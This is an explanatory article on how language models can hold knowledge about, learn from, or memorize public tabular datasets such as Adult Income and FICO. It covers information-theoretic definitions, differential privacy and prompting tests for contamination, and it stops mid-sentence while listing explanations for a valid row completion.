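# Knowledge, learning and memorization of a dataset in a language model

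## Three things a model can take from a dataset

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Much of that text comes from the web, including datasets that researchers posted for others to use, such as tables of survey answers, medical measurements, house prices and shipwreck passengers. A model trained on such a table might be able to describe it correctly without reproducing any of its rows. It might also be able to generate convincing new rows, or to reproduce the real ones. Which of these a model can do matters to anyone who tests it on a public table, and to the people whose details are in the table.

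In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) named these outcomes knowledge, learning and memorization. Bordt and colleagues first presented the paper in 2023 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

### How a table gets into a model

Most published tables are CSV (comma-separated values) files, which are plain text with one line for each row, or record, and commas between the values. The first row of Adult Income, a table of US survey answers from 1994, begins "39, State-gov, 77516, Bachelors, 13, Never-married" and ends "<=50K". This row describes a 39-year-old state employee with a bachelor's degree who had never married and earned at most $50,000. A program that collects web text for training handles that line like any other line of text.

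The dataset has many copies. The original is in the UCI Machine Learning Repository, a public dataset archive that dates from 1987. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) points out that the same archive holds an identical dataset named "Census Income", and there are more copies on Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions, and elsewhere.

Parts of a table also appear online without the rest. Data scientists often work in notebooks, documents that mix code with its output, and many publish them. A common first step is to run a command named "head", which prints the first few rows of a table. Bordt and colleagues observe that a web search for the first rows of a well-known dataset often returns results, while a search for random rows does not. They hypothesize that the first rows therefore appear more often in models' training data than the other rows.

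A model can also take in descriptions of the dataset, which may contain none of its rows. The page for UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Adult* (1996) lists the columns and the permitted values of each categorical column. The *Adult Census Income Dataset* page on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and data, repeats UCI's account of where the data came from. Ding and colleagues counted more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness alone that used the dataset. An appendix of *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) documents it in detail, including that interviewers sent in their answers by modem at the end of each day.

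During training the model processes all this as tokens, which are words, parts of words or groups of digits. At each point it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. A passage that appears once changes the model little, but one that appears a thousand times pushes it towards the same continuation each time. In a follow-up with the same main title, Bordt, Nori and colleagues (2024) describe memorization as the extreme case, in which a dataset recurs so often in the training text that the model can consistently generate it.

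Repetition also happens inside a single copy of a dataset. Adult Income records each person's education twice, as a word and as a code, so "Bachelors" and "13" appear next to each other in 5,355 rows of its training file. Each distinct value in the third column, such as the 77516 above, occurs one and a half times on average. One pass through the file therefore gives a model a lot of practice at matching "Bachelors" with "13", but almost none at reproducing a typical third value.

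### Knowledge

Facts about the Adult Income dataset itself are well documented. Barry Becker extracted it from US census data, and he and Ronny Kohavi, both then at Silicon Graphics, donated it to UCI in 1996. It has 48,842 rows, with fourteen columns of personal attributes and a label for whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year.

Bordt and colleagues define knowledge about a dataset as facts such as when the data was collected and by whom, the names of the columns, the legal values or ranges, and the character that separates values in the file. Another word for this information is metadata. For the Adult Income dataset, it includes the facts that one column is named "fnlwgt", that "Never-worked" is a permitted entry under "workclass", and that one country of origin is spelled "Holand-Netherlands".

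In this scheme, "knowledge" means only facts about the dataset, which is narrower than the everyday sense. In ordinary speech, a person knows something if they can say that graduates earn more than school leavers, or if they can recite a row of the dataset. The scheme uses other terms for both.

### Learning

The definition of learning uses the idea of a distribution. The marginal distribution of a column is how often each value occurs in it, regardless of the values in other columns. For example, YData (2023) counted the education levels in the 32,561 rows of Adult's training file and found 10,501 people who had finished high school and gone no further, 5,355 with a bachelor's degree and 413 with a doctorate.

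A conditional distribution is how often each value in one column occurs among people who share a value in another column. Ding and colleagues give an example from the US population of 1994. An income of $50,000 was at the 76th percentile overall but at the 89th among women, so about 24 percent of all people and 11 percent of women had incomes above $50,000.

The joint distribution covers all columns at once and assigns a probability to every possible complete row. Correct marginals do not add up to a correct joint distribution. If someone filled each column of a new table separately, in the right proportions, far too many rows would pair the relationship "Wife" with the sex "Male". What ties the columns together is a chain of conditional distributions:

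P(x₁, x₂, …, x₁₅) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x₁₅ | x₁, …, x₁₄)

Here x₁ is a person's age, x₂ is the type of employer, and so on to x₁₅, the income label. The bar means "given". A language model that writes a row from left to right also predicts each value given the ones before it, so if its probabilities are right at every step, their product gives the joint distribution.

Bordt and colleagues define learning from a dataset as the ability to perform tasks that depend on having learned the true joint distribution behind the data. The standard task is to predict one value in a row from the others. A model that had learned from Adult Income would give a person with a master's degree better odds of earning over $50,000 than a person who left school after ninth grade, get the size of the difference roughly right, and adjust the odds for age, hours of work and marital status. It could also generate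 plausible rows for invented people.

The "true" distribution behind Adult Income is that of a filtered survey, not of American life in general. The rows come from the Current Population Survey of March 1994. Becker kept only people over 16 with an income above $100 who worked at least an hour a week, and the Census Bureau had already capped some amounts at $99,999 to protect respondents. Because of these changes, even an economist who knew American incomes perfectly would still have something to learn from the table.

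But the economist would need it less than most people, and so would a language model, because many texts mention that people with more education tend to earn more. A model's world knowledge is what it knows from text other than the dataset, and this may be enough for a decent prediction about a table the model never saw. The definition of learning covers what a model can do but not where the ability came from, and researchers have done much of the experimental work on the subject to find that source.

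### Memorization

Bordt and colleagues write that a model has memorized a dataset when it knows more about the dataset's samples "than could be known by sampling from the true distribution". The clearest case is when the model reproduces a row perfectly, possibly to all decimal places, but reproducing parts of rows also counts.

In Adult Income, the 77516 in the first row comes from the fnlwgt column, the "final weight". Census statisticians use such weights to turn a sample of households into estimates for the whole population. According to a Census Bureau note that Hugging Face reproduces, the Bureau adjusts the weights until the survey agrees with independent population figures for each state, and for groups defined by age, sex, race and Hispanic origin. People with similar demographic characteristics should therefore have similar weights, but only within one state, and Adult Income has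 no column for the state. Someone who had the rest of the first row and knew the joint distribution perfectly could give a sensible range for the weight, but could give exactly 77516 only by luck or by having seen the row.

Entropy puts a figure on the role of luck. It is the average number of bits (answers to well-chosen yes-or-no questions) that it takes to state a value to someone who already has the distribution:

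H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. In Adult Income, the sex column, which is about two-thirds male, has 0.92 bits, and the education column, which has sixteen levels, has about 2.9. For fnlwgt, YData found 21,648 different weights in the training file and none that occurred more than 13 times, which places the entropy between 11.3 and 14.4 bits. The usual description of the column as "almost unique" is therefore a little loose. Still, a person who always guessed the most common weight would be right only about once in 2,500 tries, so a model that repeatedly got the weights right could not be guessing.

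Nobody can inspect the true distribution itself, so applying the definition strictly takes a stand-in for it.

Contamination is a model's exposure during training to data later used to evaluate it. The term describes a situation rather than something the model has retained. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025) stress in *When Large Language Models Know the Table* that this exposure can spoil a test even if the model can't recite the data verbatim. Bordt, Nori and Caruana use the term more broadly, treating knowledge, learning and memorization as different types of contamination.

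### The datasets that recur

Research on the question keeps returning to a handful of tables.

- Adult Income: the 1994 survey data described above.
- Kaggle Titanic: passengers of the ship, with name, age, ticket, fare and whether they survived. It is the practice dataset of countless beginners.
- OpenML Diabetes: glucose level, blood pressure, body mass index and other measurements, with a diabetes diagnosis to predict. OpenML is another public archive.
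- Iris: four measurements on each of 150 flowers, with the species to predict.
- California Housing: 20,640 districts, with location, median income and median house value.
- FICO: credit histories from a competition on explainable machine learning. The data is free, but only to people who register and sign a usage agreement, and its creators never posted the file on the open web.
- Spaceship Titanic: invented passengers of an invented spacecraft, which Kaggle released in 2022.

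The last two serve as controls because the models that researchers first tested had probably not trained on them. They may not work as controls for later models. A dataset released in 2022 could be in training text that runs to 2025, and a single participant could expose a registered file to training by uploading it.

### Why tables, and why it matters

The three things are easier to distinguish in tables than in prose such as novels or news articles. A model that completes a sentence correctly may remember it or may just be good at English, and no one can write down the "true distribution" of a novel. Tables have named columns, so a researcher can test for knowledge without using any rows. There is usually a canonical file, so "word for word" has a definite meaning. The order of the rows is often arbitrary; in Adult Income it is random, so the rows above a given row give no clue to what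 it contains. Many tables also have a column, such as fnlwgt or the passengers' names in Kaggle Titanic, whose values nobody could work out from the rest of the row.

Not every table has all of these. Iris contains many near-duplicate rows, so a model can complete some of them by chance or by sensible prediction. Bordt and colleagues warn in their follow-up that a count of correctly completed rows means little without considering the dataset's entropy.

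The distinction matters most immediately for whether benchmark scores can be trusted. Developers use public tables to measure how well a language model predicts, say, a diagnosis from a patient's measurements. If the model memorized the answers, the test measures recall. If it learned the distribution from the test rows, it had help that it won't have with a new hospital's patients. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) looked at five papers on language models for tables and found that all of them relied on public datasets that were almost certainly in the training text, and none checked for contamination. One of the five evaluated its model on 169 datasets from Kaggle.

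Privacy depends mainly on memorization, since column names and general patterns do not expose any individual. Adult Income leaves out birth dates and postal codes, although *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* notes that its rows may be linkable to the original survey records. Other popular tables reveal much more. COMPAS, which the news organization ProPublica published in 2016 to audit a tool for predicting reoffending, gives the full names, dates of birth and criminal histories of defendants in Broward County, Florida. A model that had memorized some of its rows could reveal a named person's old charge in answer to a stranger's question.

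Copyright and licence terms also apply most directly to reproduction. ProPublica's terms forbid republishing the full COMPAS data, and UCI's licence for Adult Income allows copying if the copier gives credit, which a model reciting rows may well not do.

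## Why the three can come apart in theory

An invented table shows how much knowledge, learning and memorization can differ. Each of its 1,000 rows records whether a person smokes, whether they have a certain disease, and their six-digit ID. In the population the rows are drawn from, 30 percent of people smoke, and 40 percent of smokers and 10 percent of nonsmokers have the disease. A computer picked each ID at random from the million possible ones, so the ID is unrelated to smoking or health.

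The comparison uses bits, the unit of entropy. If a model gives a value probability p, encoding that value with the model's help takes −log₂ p bits. A probability of one half takes one bit, a quarter takes two, and one in a million takes 19.93. A row therefore takes fewer bits when the model predicts it better.

### The example in bits

Suppose a model is given a description of the table but none of its rows. The description specifies two yes-or-no columns and a six-digit ID column, but not which answers are common. Each answer takes one bit to encode and the ID takes 19.93 bits, for a total of 21.93 bits per row.

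A model that has learned the joint distribution does better on the first two columns. Most people do not smoke, so the smoker column takes only 0.88 bits on average. The disease column takes 0.62 bits if the model uses the smoker column to predict it, and 0.70 if it uses only the overall disease rate of 19 percent. The ID still takes 19.93 bits, so the total is 21.43.

If a model has memorized the file and predicts its rows in order, with a probability of 99 percent on each correct row, encoding a row takes only about 0.015 bits.

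| What the model has | Smoker | Disease | ID | One row | 1,000 rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal values only | 1.00 | 1.00 | 19.93 | 21.93 | 21,932 |
| Each column's marginal distribution | 0.88 | 0.70 | 19.93 | 21.51 | 21,514 |
| The joint distribution | 0.88 | 0.62 | 19.93 | 21.43 | 21,432 |
| The rows, in order | – | – | – | 0.015 | 15 |

Learning saves half a bit per row, or about 500 bits over the whole table. Memorization saves another 21,400 bits, nearly all of them in the ID column. Better learning cannot provide these extra savings because the IDs follow no pattern. A model that has learned the distribution perfectly still guesses an ID correctly only once in a million tries. If it guessed each of the 1,000 IDs once, it would have about one chance in a thousand of getting any right.

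The three also grow differently as the table gets longer. The metadata fits in a sentence or two whether the table has a thousand rows or a million. The distribution is three numbers, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, at either size. More rows only make the estimates of those numbers more accurate. The estimated smoking rate is typically off by 1.4 percentage points with 1,000 rows and by 0.05 with a million. But each row adds another record, and a million records take 21.4 million bits. A model could therefore have room for the metadata and the distribution but almost none of the records.

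Each of the three can also occur alone. The model trained on the description but not the table has only knowledge. A model has only learning if it picked up the three numbers from medical studies of the same population and was never trained on the table. A model has only memorization if it can recite the first five rows after training on them a thousand times, since five rows give very little information about how common the disease is.

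### The formal version

Brown, Bun and colleagues (2020), in *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?*, measure memorization as the information that a model and its dataset share once the true distribution is known:

I(X; M | P) = H(X | P) − H(X | M, P)

X is the dataset, M is the trained model and P is the distribution that produced the rows. Brown and colleagues explain the formula with an "informed observer" who knows P but has not seen the data. H(X | P) is this observer's uncertainty about the dataset, and H(X | M, P) is the uncertainty left after the observer examines the model. The difference is the information about these particular rows that the observer gains from the model.

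For the smoking table, the observer starts with 21,432 bits of uncertainty. If the model contains only the three true numbers, the observer finds out nothing new, so memorization is zero. If the model can recite the file, the uncertainty disappears, so memorization is 21,432 bits.

A model that learned from the sample falls slightly above zero, because learning from a finite table nearly always picks up a few of its chance features. For example, the model might have stored that 312 people in the table smoke, where the observer expected about 300. The exact counts of smokers, of smokers with the disease and of non-smokers with the disease together carry only about 16 bits about the sample, out of 21,432.

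This definition averages over all possible datasets and models, but a researcher usually has one of each. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, wanted a value for a single example in a single model. They replaced entropy with the length of the shortest description of the example. No program can compute that length in general, so they estimated it from the probabilities models assign to the example.

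Their estimate compares two lengths. With only a reference model, which stands in for the true distribution, stating example x takes −log p_reference(x) bits. With both the reference model and the trained model at hand, it takes −log max{p_model(x), p_reference(x)}, because one can use whichever predicts x better. Subtracting the second length from the first gives the memorization of x:

max(0, log p_model(x) − log p_reference(x))

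One row describes a smoker who has the disease and whose ID is 418205. Its true probability is 0.3 × 0.4 × one in a million, so encoding it takes 22.99 bits under the true distribution. If the trained model gives the row a probability of 90 percent, encoding it with the model takes 0.15 bits, so the model has memorized 22.84 bits of it.

The reference model is necessary because a model can assign a text high probability without having memorized it. Morris and colleagues give the example of a training text that asks for 2¹⁰⁰ and gives the 31-digit answer. A model that is good at arithmetic could produce all 31 digits without having seen them. To estimate how many bits a model can store, they ran experiments with random strings, whose true distribution they knew and used as the reference. For ordinary text, they used a model trained on far more text of the same kind.

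The formula can be misleading when the amounts are small. The model that represents only the legal values needs 21.93 bits for the row above, 1.06 fewer than the true distribution, because the row is unusual. The formula counts those 1.06 bits as memorization, even though the model was never trained on the row. The average over all rows is 0.34 bits, because rows on which the model does worse than the reference count as zero rather than negative. This error is small next to the 20 bits for an ID, but it would matter a lot in a table without IDs.

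Both formulas divide information into two parts, what the true distribution accounts for and the rest, so neither has a separate term for knowledge. In Brown and colleagues' setup, the learner knows in advance what kind of problem it faces. That includes the legal values, since a distribution over smoking and disease can't be defined without specifying the possible answers. Knowing these values therefore counts as neither learning nor memorization. Facts such as who collected the table do not appear in the formula at all, because they make no row more or less likely.

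In Morris and colleagues' version, whether metadata counts as memorization depends on the reference model. Suppose the trained model's training data includes the Adult Income dataset and the reference model's does not. The trained model will give the misspelling "Holand-Netherlands" a higher probability than the reference model does, and the formula will count the difference as memorization, although the spelling is a fact about the dataset as a whole.

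### Does learning require memorization?

The smoking table is easy to learn from because its two yes-or-no columns have only four combinations. Even the rarest, a non-smoker with the disease, appears about 70 times in 1,000 rows. Twenty such columns would have more than a million combinations, so almost all of them would be missing from 1,000 rows, and many others might appear only once. Those single appearances are the basis of a serious argument that accurate learning requires memorization.

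Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, models data as a mixture of many subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, include many species, each seen from different angles and in different surroundings. In a long-tailed mixture, a few subpopulations are common and a great many are rare, so many of the rare ones appear only once in a dataset.

Some of those single examples come from groups so rare that the model will probably never be given another member, so memorizing them doesn't improve its predictions. Others come from groups that make up about one in n of the population. Memorizing the label of such an example (the value to predict, such as the species) can make the model right about the whole group. A single example doesn't show which kind of group it came from, so a learner must memorize the labels of the useless examples to get the benefit of the useful ones.

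Feldman defines label memorization by leaving an example out:

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[correct label for i, trained on S] − Pr[correct label for i, trained on S without i]

A is the training procedure, S is the dataset and i is one example in it. The value is near one if the model gets the label right only when the example was in its training data.

Feldman also calculates how much higher a learner's error rate is if it doesn't memorize. In one calculation, there are 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, and the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i. About 17 percent of the examples are then the only ones from their subpopulation, and a learner that doesn't fit them has an error rate about 7 percentage points higher than the best possible.

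Later experiments on images support the argument. According to Feldman, work with Chiyuan Zhang showed that removing memorized examples from the training set significantly lowers a model's accuracy. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) used a version of the ImageNet photo collection in which some categories have very few training images. When the training method suppressed memorization, the model failed to learn categories with fewer than 80 images. Accuracy on larger categories only sometimes rose. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) argues that a model can also combine rare things it has memorized.

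Feldman's theorem concerns only labels. Under the theorem, a model trained on a medical table would have to remember that one unusual patient had the disease, but not that patient's ID. Brown and colleagues proved the stronger result that a model may have to memorize details irrelevant to its task.

In one of their problems, each example is a string of d bits that belongs to a cluster. The cluster fixes the bits at a few positions, and coin flips set the rest. The task is to say which cluster a new string belongs to. After a single example from a cluster, a learner cannot tell the fixed bits from the random ones, so it has to keep most of the string's bits to recognize the next member. If the clusters are equally common and there are as many clusters as examples, about 37 percent of the examples are the only ones from their cluster.

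Brown and colleagues proved that in such problems any learner whose accuracy is close to the best possible must have I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd). This means the model must hold at least a fixed fraction of all the bits in the dataset, beyond what the true distribution explains. They also trained simple classifiers on artificial data of this kind and tried to reconstruct individual examples by querying the classifiers. On average they recovered over 97 percent of the bits.

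In *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025) calculated how much less a learner must memorize as it gets more examples from a cluster. In two natural versions of the problem, the requirement falls roughly as d/n, where n is now the number of examples from that cluster. Leaving aside constants and logarithmic factors, a cluster with 10,000 dimensions requires about 10,000 bits of memorization when the learner has one example and about 100 bits when it has a hundred. In the yes-or-no version, the requirement drops to nearly zero beyond about √d × log d examples, or roughly 900 in this case.

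It is uncertain how much of this applies to real data. The proofs by Brown and colleagues assume that the subpopulations are independent, which they call a significant simplification for language or images. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, concludes that it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets. A language model also has world knowledge, so if a kind of patient appears once in a table but is common in medical writing, the model has less to gain from remembering the row.

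In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) trained 18 language models, with between 0.5 and 13 billion parameters, on artificial languages, each with a grammar that fixes the exact probability of every string. They counted a string as memorized once a model predicted it better than a model trained without it ever did. Models memorized different strings at different points in training. By the time a model predicted new strings best, it had often memorized some of the strings it was trained on.

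Ghosh and colleagues reduced the amount of memorization, though, and improved learning by temporarily withholding strings that a model had already learned. Their finding is about repeated passes over the same data, so it applies most directly to a table that appears many times in the training text.

These results limit how cleanly accuracy and memorization can separate in practice, but they don't change the definitions. The theorem of Brown and colleagues gives a minimum for I(X; M | P) in an accurate model, which could not be stated if accuracy and memorization were the same quantity. Brown and colleagues also point out that a learner who already knew P could ignore the dataset, write down the best possible predictor and memorize nothing. Memorization becomes necessary because the learner has to work out P from too few examples.

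So if a table has many rare groups, we shouldn't expect a model to learn to predict every group well from the table alone without retaining anything about individual rows. It is easy to build a model that does this for the smoking table. The theorems concern the information a model contains, and Brown and colleagues note that the theorems don't settle whether anyone could extract that information efficiently.

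### Differential privacy

It is possible to limit memorization in advance. Differential privacy is a guarantee about a training procedure: adding, removing or changing one record may alter the probability of any outcome only slightly. For two datasets S and S′ that differ in one record, and any set E of possible outcomes,

Pr[A(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(S′) ∈ E] + δ

A is again the training procedure, which must involve some randomness. ε (epsilon) limits how much one record can change the probability of an outcome. At ε = 0.1, one record can raise it by about 10 percent. δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions to that limit.

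Suppose someone wants to publish the number of smokers in the table. Changing one record changes the count by at most one, so adding a random error of two or three people is enough to hide any individual at ε = 0.5. This noise shifts the published smoking rate by 0.2 or 0.3 percentage points. That adds little to the learner's error, which is already 1.4 points because the table is only a sample.

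An ID gets much stronger protection. Feldman proves that if a value is unpredictable from everything else, the chance that the model gets it right is at most e^ε times the chance of the best guess, plus δ. With δ near zero and ε = 1, a model could complete a row with the right ID at most 2.7 times in a million. The same setting gives no protection for the disease column, because guessing that a smoker is healthy is already right 60 percent of the time, and 2.7 × 60 percent is more than 100 percent. Limiting the model to 66 percent would require an ε of 0.1.

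Differential privacy therefore permits learning and bounds memorization, including, as Brown and colleagues note, the quantity I(X; M | P). By the long-tail argument, it also lowers accuracy, because a procedure that cannot depend much on any one record cannot learn from a group's only record. Feldman cites image classifiers from 2017 that reached 98 percent accuracy on handwritten digits with differential privacy and 99.2 percent without it. On photographs of house numbers, the figures were 82.7 and 92.8 percent. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) attributes the lost accuracy to atypical examples, which a model can recognize only by memorizing them. Researchers have nevertheless trained language models with differential privacy.

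A model can violate differential privacy without memorizing its data. *Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) describes privacy as whether an output reveals sensitive data, usually about an individual, and memorization as whether the model has retained specific examples. A model that reports the exact number of smokers, 312, breaks differential privacy because changing one person's answer would certainly change the output. Yet the count contains only about six bits of information about the table.

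The guarantee also weakens when data is repeated. If a person's row appears ten times, the effective ε is ten times as large, so an ε of 0.5 becomes 5 and the factor e^ε grows from 1.6 to 148. A guarantee that covers each copy separately would give little protection to a popular table with many copies on the web.

### Where the definitions strain

The definitions fit the smoking table because it is a random sample from a known distribution and has an unpredictable column, but real tables can lack either of these properties.

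*Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) treats memorization as a question about the gap between the unknown distribution behind the data and the "empirical" distribution, which gives each row of the dataset equal probability. One could argue that a complete list of the Titanic's passengers has no such gap, because the ship sailed once, with one set of people on board, and they were not sampled from anything larger. If the true distribution is simply those passengers, then a draw from it is a real person with a real name and ticket number. A model that recited the list would reproduce only the true distribution, and by the definition of Bordt and colleagues it would have memorized nothing.

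*Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen, 2024) quotes a definition that gives this behaviour the opposite name. Under that definition, a model has "perfect memorization" if sampling from it is identical to sampling from its training data.

We can solve this by treating the passenger list as one result of a process that could have gone differently, since other people could have bought the tickets. Names and ticket numbers then become unpredictable again, and reciting them counts as memorization. No observation can confirm this modelling choice, but any test that has a model complete a passenger's name depends on it. The share of women who survived is still hard to classify, because it is part of the joint distribution but also a historical fact that a model can learn from books about the disaster.

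Two or three copies of the same row are enough to distort some measures, and Bordt and colleagues assume only that a dataset does not consist of many copies. Feldman's definition compares training with and without one example. If a row appears twice, leaving out one copy changes little because the other remains, so each copy scores near zero even if the model can recite the row perfectly.

Leaving out all the copies together solves the problem for exact duplicates. For near-duplicates, somebody has to decide how similar two rows must be to count as copies. Satvaty and colleagues report that one group found up to twice as much memorization in text when it counted close matches as well as exact ones. Counting close matches suits prose, where a changed comma rarely matters, but in a table, two rows that differ in one digit of the ID may describe different people.

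Columns with low entropy contain little to memorize. Without its IDs, the smoking table has 1.5 bits of entropy per row, and someone who always answers "non-smoker, no disease" gets 63 percent of the rows exactly right. Completing one such row correctly is therefore almost no evidence that a model has memorized the table. Completing ten in a row would be better evidence, because someone who always gives that same answer would get ten consecutive rows right only about 1 percent of the time.

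Ghosh and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that counts from 1 to 1,000. The sequence may well be in its training data, but the model can produce it without having memorized it. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) argues for this reason that memorization should not be defined as producing a training string on request. The definition should depend on whether a model that never saw the string would do as well.

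That comparison depends on which other model one chooses. Ghosh and colleagues imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The German speaker could have predicted many of the words anyway, so the English speaker has to memorize more to recite it.

They found a similar dependence in experiments with three strings that appeared with different frequencies in the training data. When they counted a string as memorized once the model predicted it well enough to meet a fixed standard, the model memorized the most frequent string first, after 6 passes through the data, and the least frequent last, after 12. When they instead compared the model with one trained without the string, the order reversed. A frequent string shares more of its patterns with other strings, so a model can predict it fairly well without having trained on it.

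Morris and colleagues ran into the problem when they measured memorization in small models by comparing them with a larger "oracle" model. As the training set grew, measured memorization rose and then fell, partly because the small models became worse than the oracle at predicting the text.

For a table, choosing a reference model means choosing a population. Suppose the smoking table comes from one hospital, where 40 percent of smokers have the disease, compared with 20 percent nationally. A model that has correctly learned the hospital's rate gives each ill smoker's diagnosis twice the probability that a reference model built from national data gives it. This comparison counts one bit of memorization for each of about 120 patients, although the model has retained nothing about any of them.

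## Asking for metadata and for sample rows

The simplest way to find out what a model retained from a table is to ask it. Like ordinary customers, Bordt and colleagues could send text to a model and read the reply, but could not inspect its training data or the probabilities it assigned. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2023, on ten tables, asking first about metadata and then for whole rows.

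### Questions in chat

Chat models sometimes make things up, so Bordt and colleagues recommend asking them about facts that are easy to check, for example in a datasheet (a document in which a dataset's creators describe it). GPT-4 correctly listed the possible values of the "Occupation" column in Adult Income and could also give example rows.

GPT-4's answers about its own training were less reliable. When asked for the column names of FICO, the credit dataset that requires registration, it replied that it did not know them because it had never seen the dataset in training. A model has no list of its training texts, so this reply was weak evidence about the training data. A different prompt showed that GPT-4 could give the column names.

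### Zero-knowledge prompting

Chat models often need worked examples in the prompt before they give the right kind of answer. Examples from FICO would have revealed some of the dataset to the model, so Bordt and colleagues took them from other datasets, a technique they call zero-knowledge prompting. The model learns the task from the prompt but almost nothing about the table being tested.

Their feature-names test ("feature" is another word for column) has three parts:

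1. An instruction tells the model that it will get a dataset's name and some of its column names, and must list the remaining ones.
2. Five worked examples follow. One gives the name "IRIS" and the column "sepal_length", and then the correct answer: sepal_width, petal_length, petal_width, species. The others do the same for Adult Income, Kaggle Titanic, California Housing and Wine, a table of chemical measurements.
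3. The prompt ends with the name "fico" and the first column, "RiskPerformance". The model has to supply the rest.

Both models listed the FICO columns. The answer that Bordt and colleagues reproduce has 23 names, including "MSinceMostRecentInqexcl7days" and "NumBank2NatlTradesWHighUtilization". These names are too specific to guess, and nothing in the five examples is about credit. The test was also easy to score on every table, because a model's answer either matched the names in the file exactly or was completely different.

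GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correctly gave the column names of eight of the ten tables. They failed on Spaceship Titanic, which was too new to be in their training data, and on Pneumonia, a hospital table that has never been public. To test for legal values, Bordt and colleagues had the models write rows and checked whether the entries had the right format. The results matched those for column names, except on a second diabetes table, from the scikit-learn library, where they were unclear.

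In their follow-up, Bordt and colleagues also tested a later version of GPT-4 on Spaceship Titanic. This version was trained on data up to December 2023, after the dataset's release. It could give the table's column names and legal values, but none of the tests for memorized rows found any.

### Tests on fifteen models

Ronval, Dupont and Nijssen (2025), in *Detection of Large Language Model Contamination with Tabular Data*, extended the metadata tests to 15 models and nine tables. They used three tests of knowledge:

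- Uninformed feature list: the model gets only the dataset's name and must list the columns.
- Informed feature list: the prompt also includes some of the columns.
- Recognition from features: the model gets the columns and must name the dataset.

To grade an answer, a program looks up each expected word in an English dictionary. If some of the words are not in the dictionary, the model passes by producing any one of those, since it would be unlikely to do so by chance. If all the words are in the dictionary, the model must produce every one. A limit on answer length keeps the model from passing by listing many guesses.

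This rule is much stricter for some tables than for others. A model would pass on Adult Income by answering only "fnlwgt", but on a table with plain column names it would have to give the complete list. Silvestri and colleagues also object that the result is only a yes or a no, which doesn't show how strong the evidence is.

All five closed models, from OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini families, gave a lot of correct information about the datasets. So did most of the eight models with public weights but private training data, such as Llama 3 and Mistral. GPT-J and T0, two older models with public training data, gave little or none. Only the closed models gave correct information about the Spaceship Titanic dataset. No model did so for a table about the recurrence of thyroid cancer, which came out long after the models' training ended, so the tests probably produce few false positives.

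Ronval and colleagues conclude that larger and more closed models are more likely to be contaminated. Their design can't separate the two factors well, because for hardware reasons they ran only the smallest version of each open model. Size doesn't fully explain the results, though, since T0 passed only two tests despite having 11 billion parameters, more than the versions of Llama 3 and Mistral they tested.

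False negatives are a bigger problem, so a failed test is weak evidence that a model lacks the metadata. Gemini 1.5 often replied that it lacked the information to answer questions that Gemini 1.0 had answered correctly, and Gemma 2 responded to the recognition test by writing code. Including some column names in the prompt usually led to more passes, so some of the models that failed the uninformed test had learned the table.

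Ronval and colleagues also distinguish knowledge from memorization differently from Bordt and colleagues, whose definition of metadata includes legal values. Ronval and colleagues count a test of these values as a memorization test. In another memorization test, they ask the model to name a dataset from four random rows. By default, they write a row as "The [column name] is [value]", so the model could recognize the dataset from the column names without remembering any rows.

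### Metadata without the file

*Limited Reference, Reliable Generation* (2025) tested GPT-4o on a table about heart disease and found that it reproduced column names such as "ST_Slope" and "RestingECG" exactly. The paper takes this as a sign of memorization. But column names are the same for every patient and appear in descriptions of the dataset and in published code that uses it, so the model could have learned them without memorizing any patient's data.

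Access to the FICO file requires registration, but researchers have discussed the dataset in public papers. A model could have learned all 23 column names from those papers, or from code that analyses the data, without training on any of the rows. Passing a metadata test therefore shows that the training data included some text about the dataset, but not necessarily the file itself.

### Completing a row

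Documentation rarely explains how the columns vary together, so testing whether a model knows their distribution comes closer to testing what it knows about the rows. In conditional completion, Bordt and colleagues give the model the first few values of a row from the real table and ask it to continue the row as it occurs in the dataset. They count the model's next value as valid if any row in the table has the same beginning followed by that value.

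They compare the model with a random draw from the column's marginal distribution. Suppose the next column is sex, and two-thirds of the people in the table are male. A random draw gives "male" two-thirds of the time, so it matches the person's recorded sex about 56 percent of the time. A model that reliably does better must be doing something other than drawing at random from that distribution.

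On Adult Income, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did at least as well as the baseline on every column shown and significantly better on some, including the numerical education code. On FICO they also completed some columns well, but did significantly worse than the random draws on at least one, which suggests that they had learned very little about that column.

The baseline of random draws is fairly easy to beat. Someone who always answered "male" would be right 67 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for random draws, and would need nothing else from the row. A small advantage over the baseline may therefore mean only that the model has learned the most common value.

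The education code is better evidence because few texts outside this dataset would pair "Bachelors" with 13. But learning the code takes very few rows. The first ten rows of the file, which people print most often, include the codes for high-school graduates and people with bachelor's degrees. A model trained only on these ten rows could get the code right for everyone in those two groups, who make up nearly half the table.

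### Four explanations for a valid completion

One of the test prompts describes a 51-year-old widowed private-sector employee with some college education, and the model's answer for the occupation is "Adm-clerical", the dataset's term for office work. Bordt and colleagues list four ways in which a model could arrive at a valid completion:

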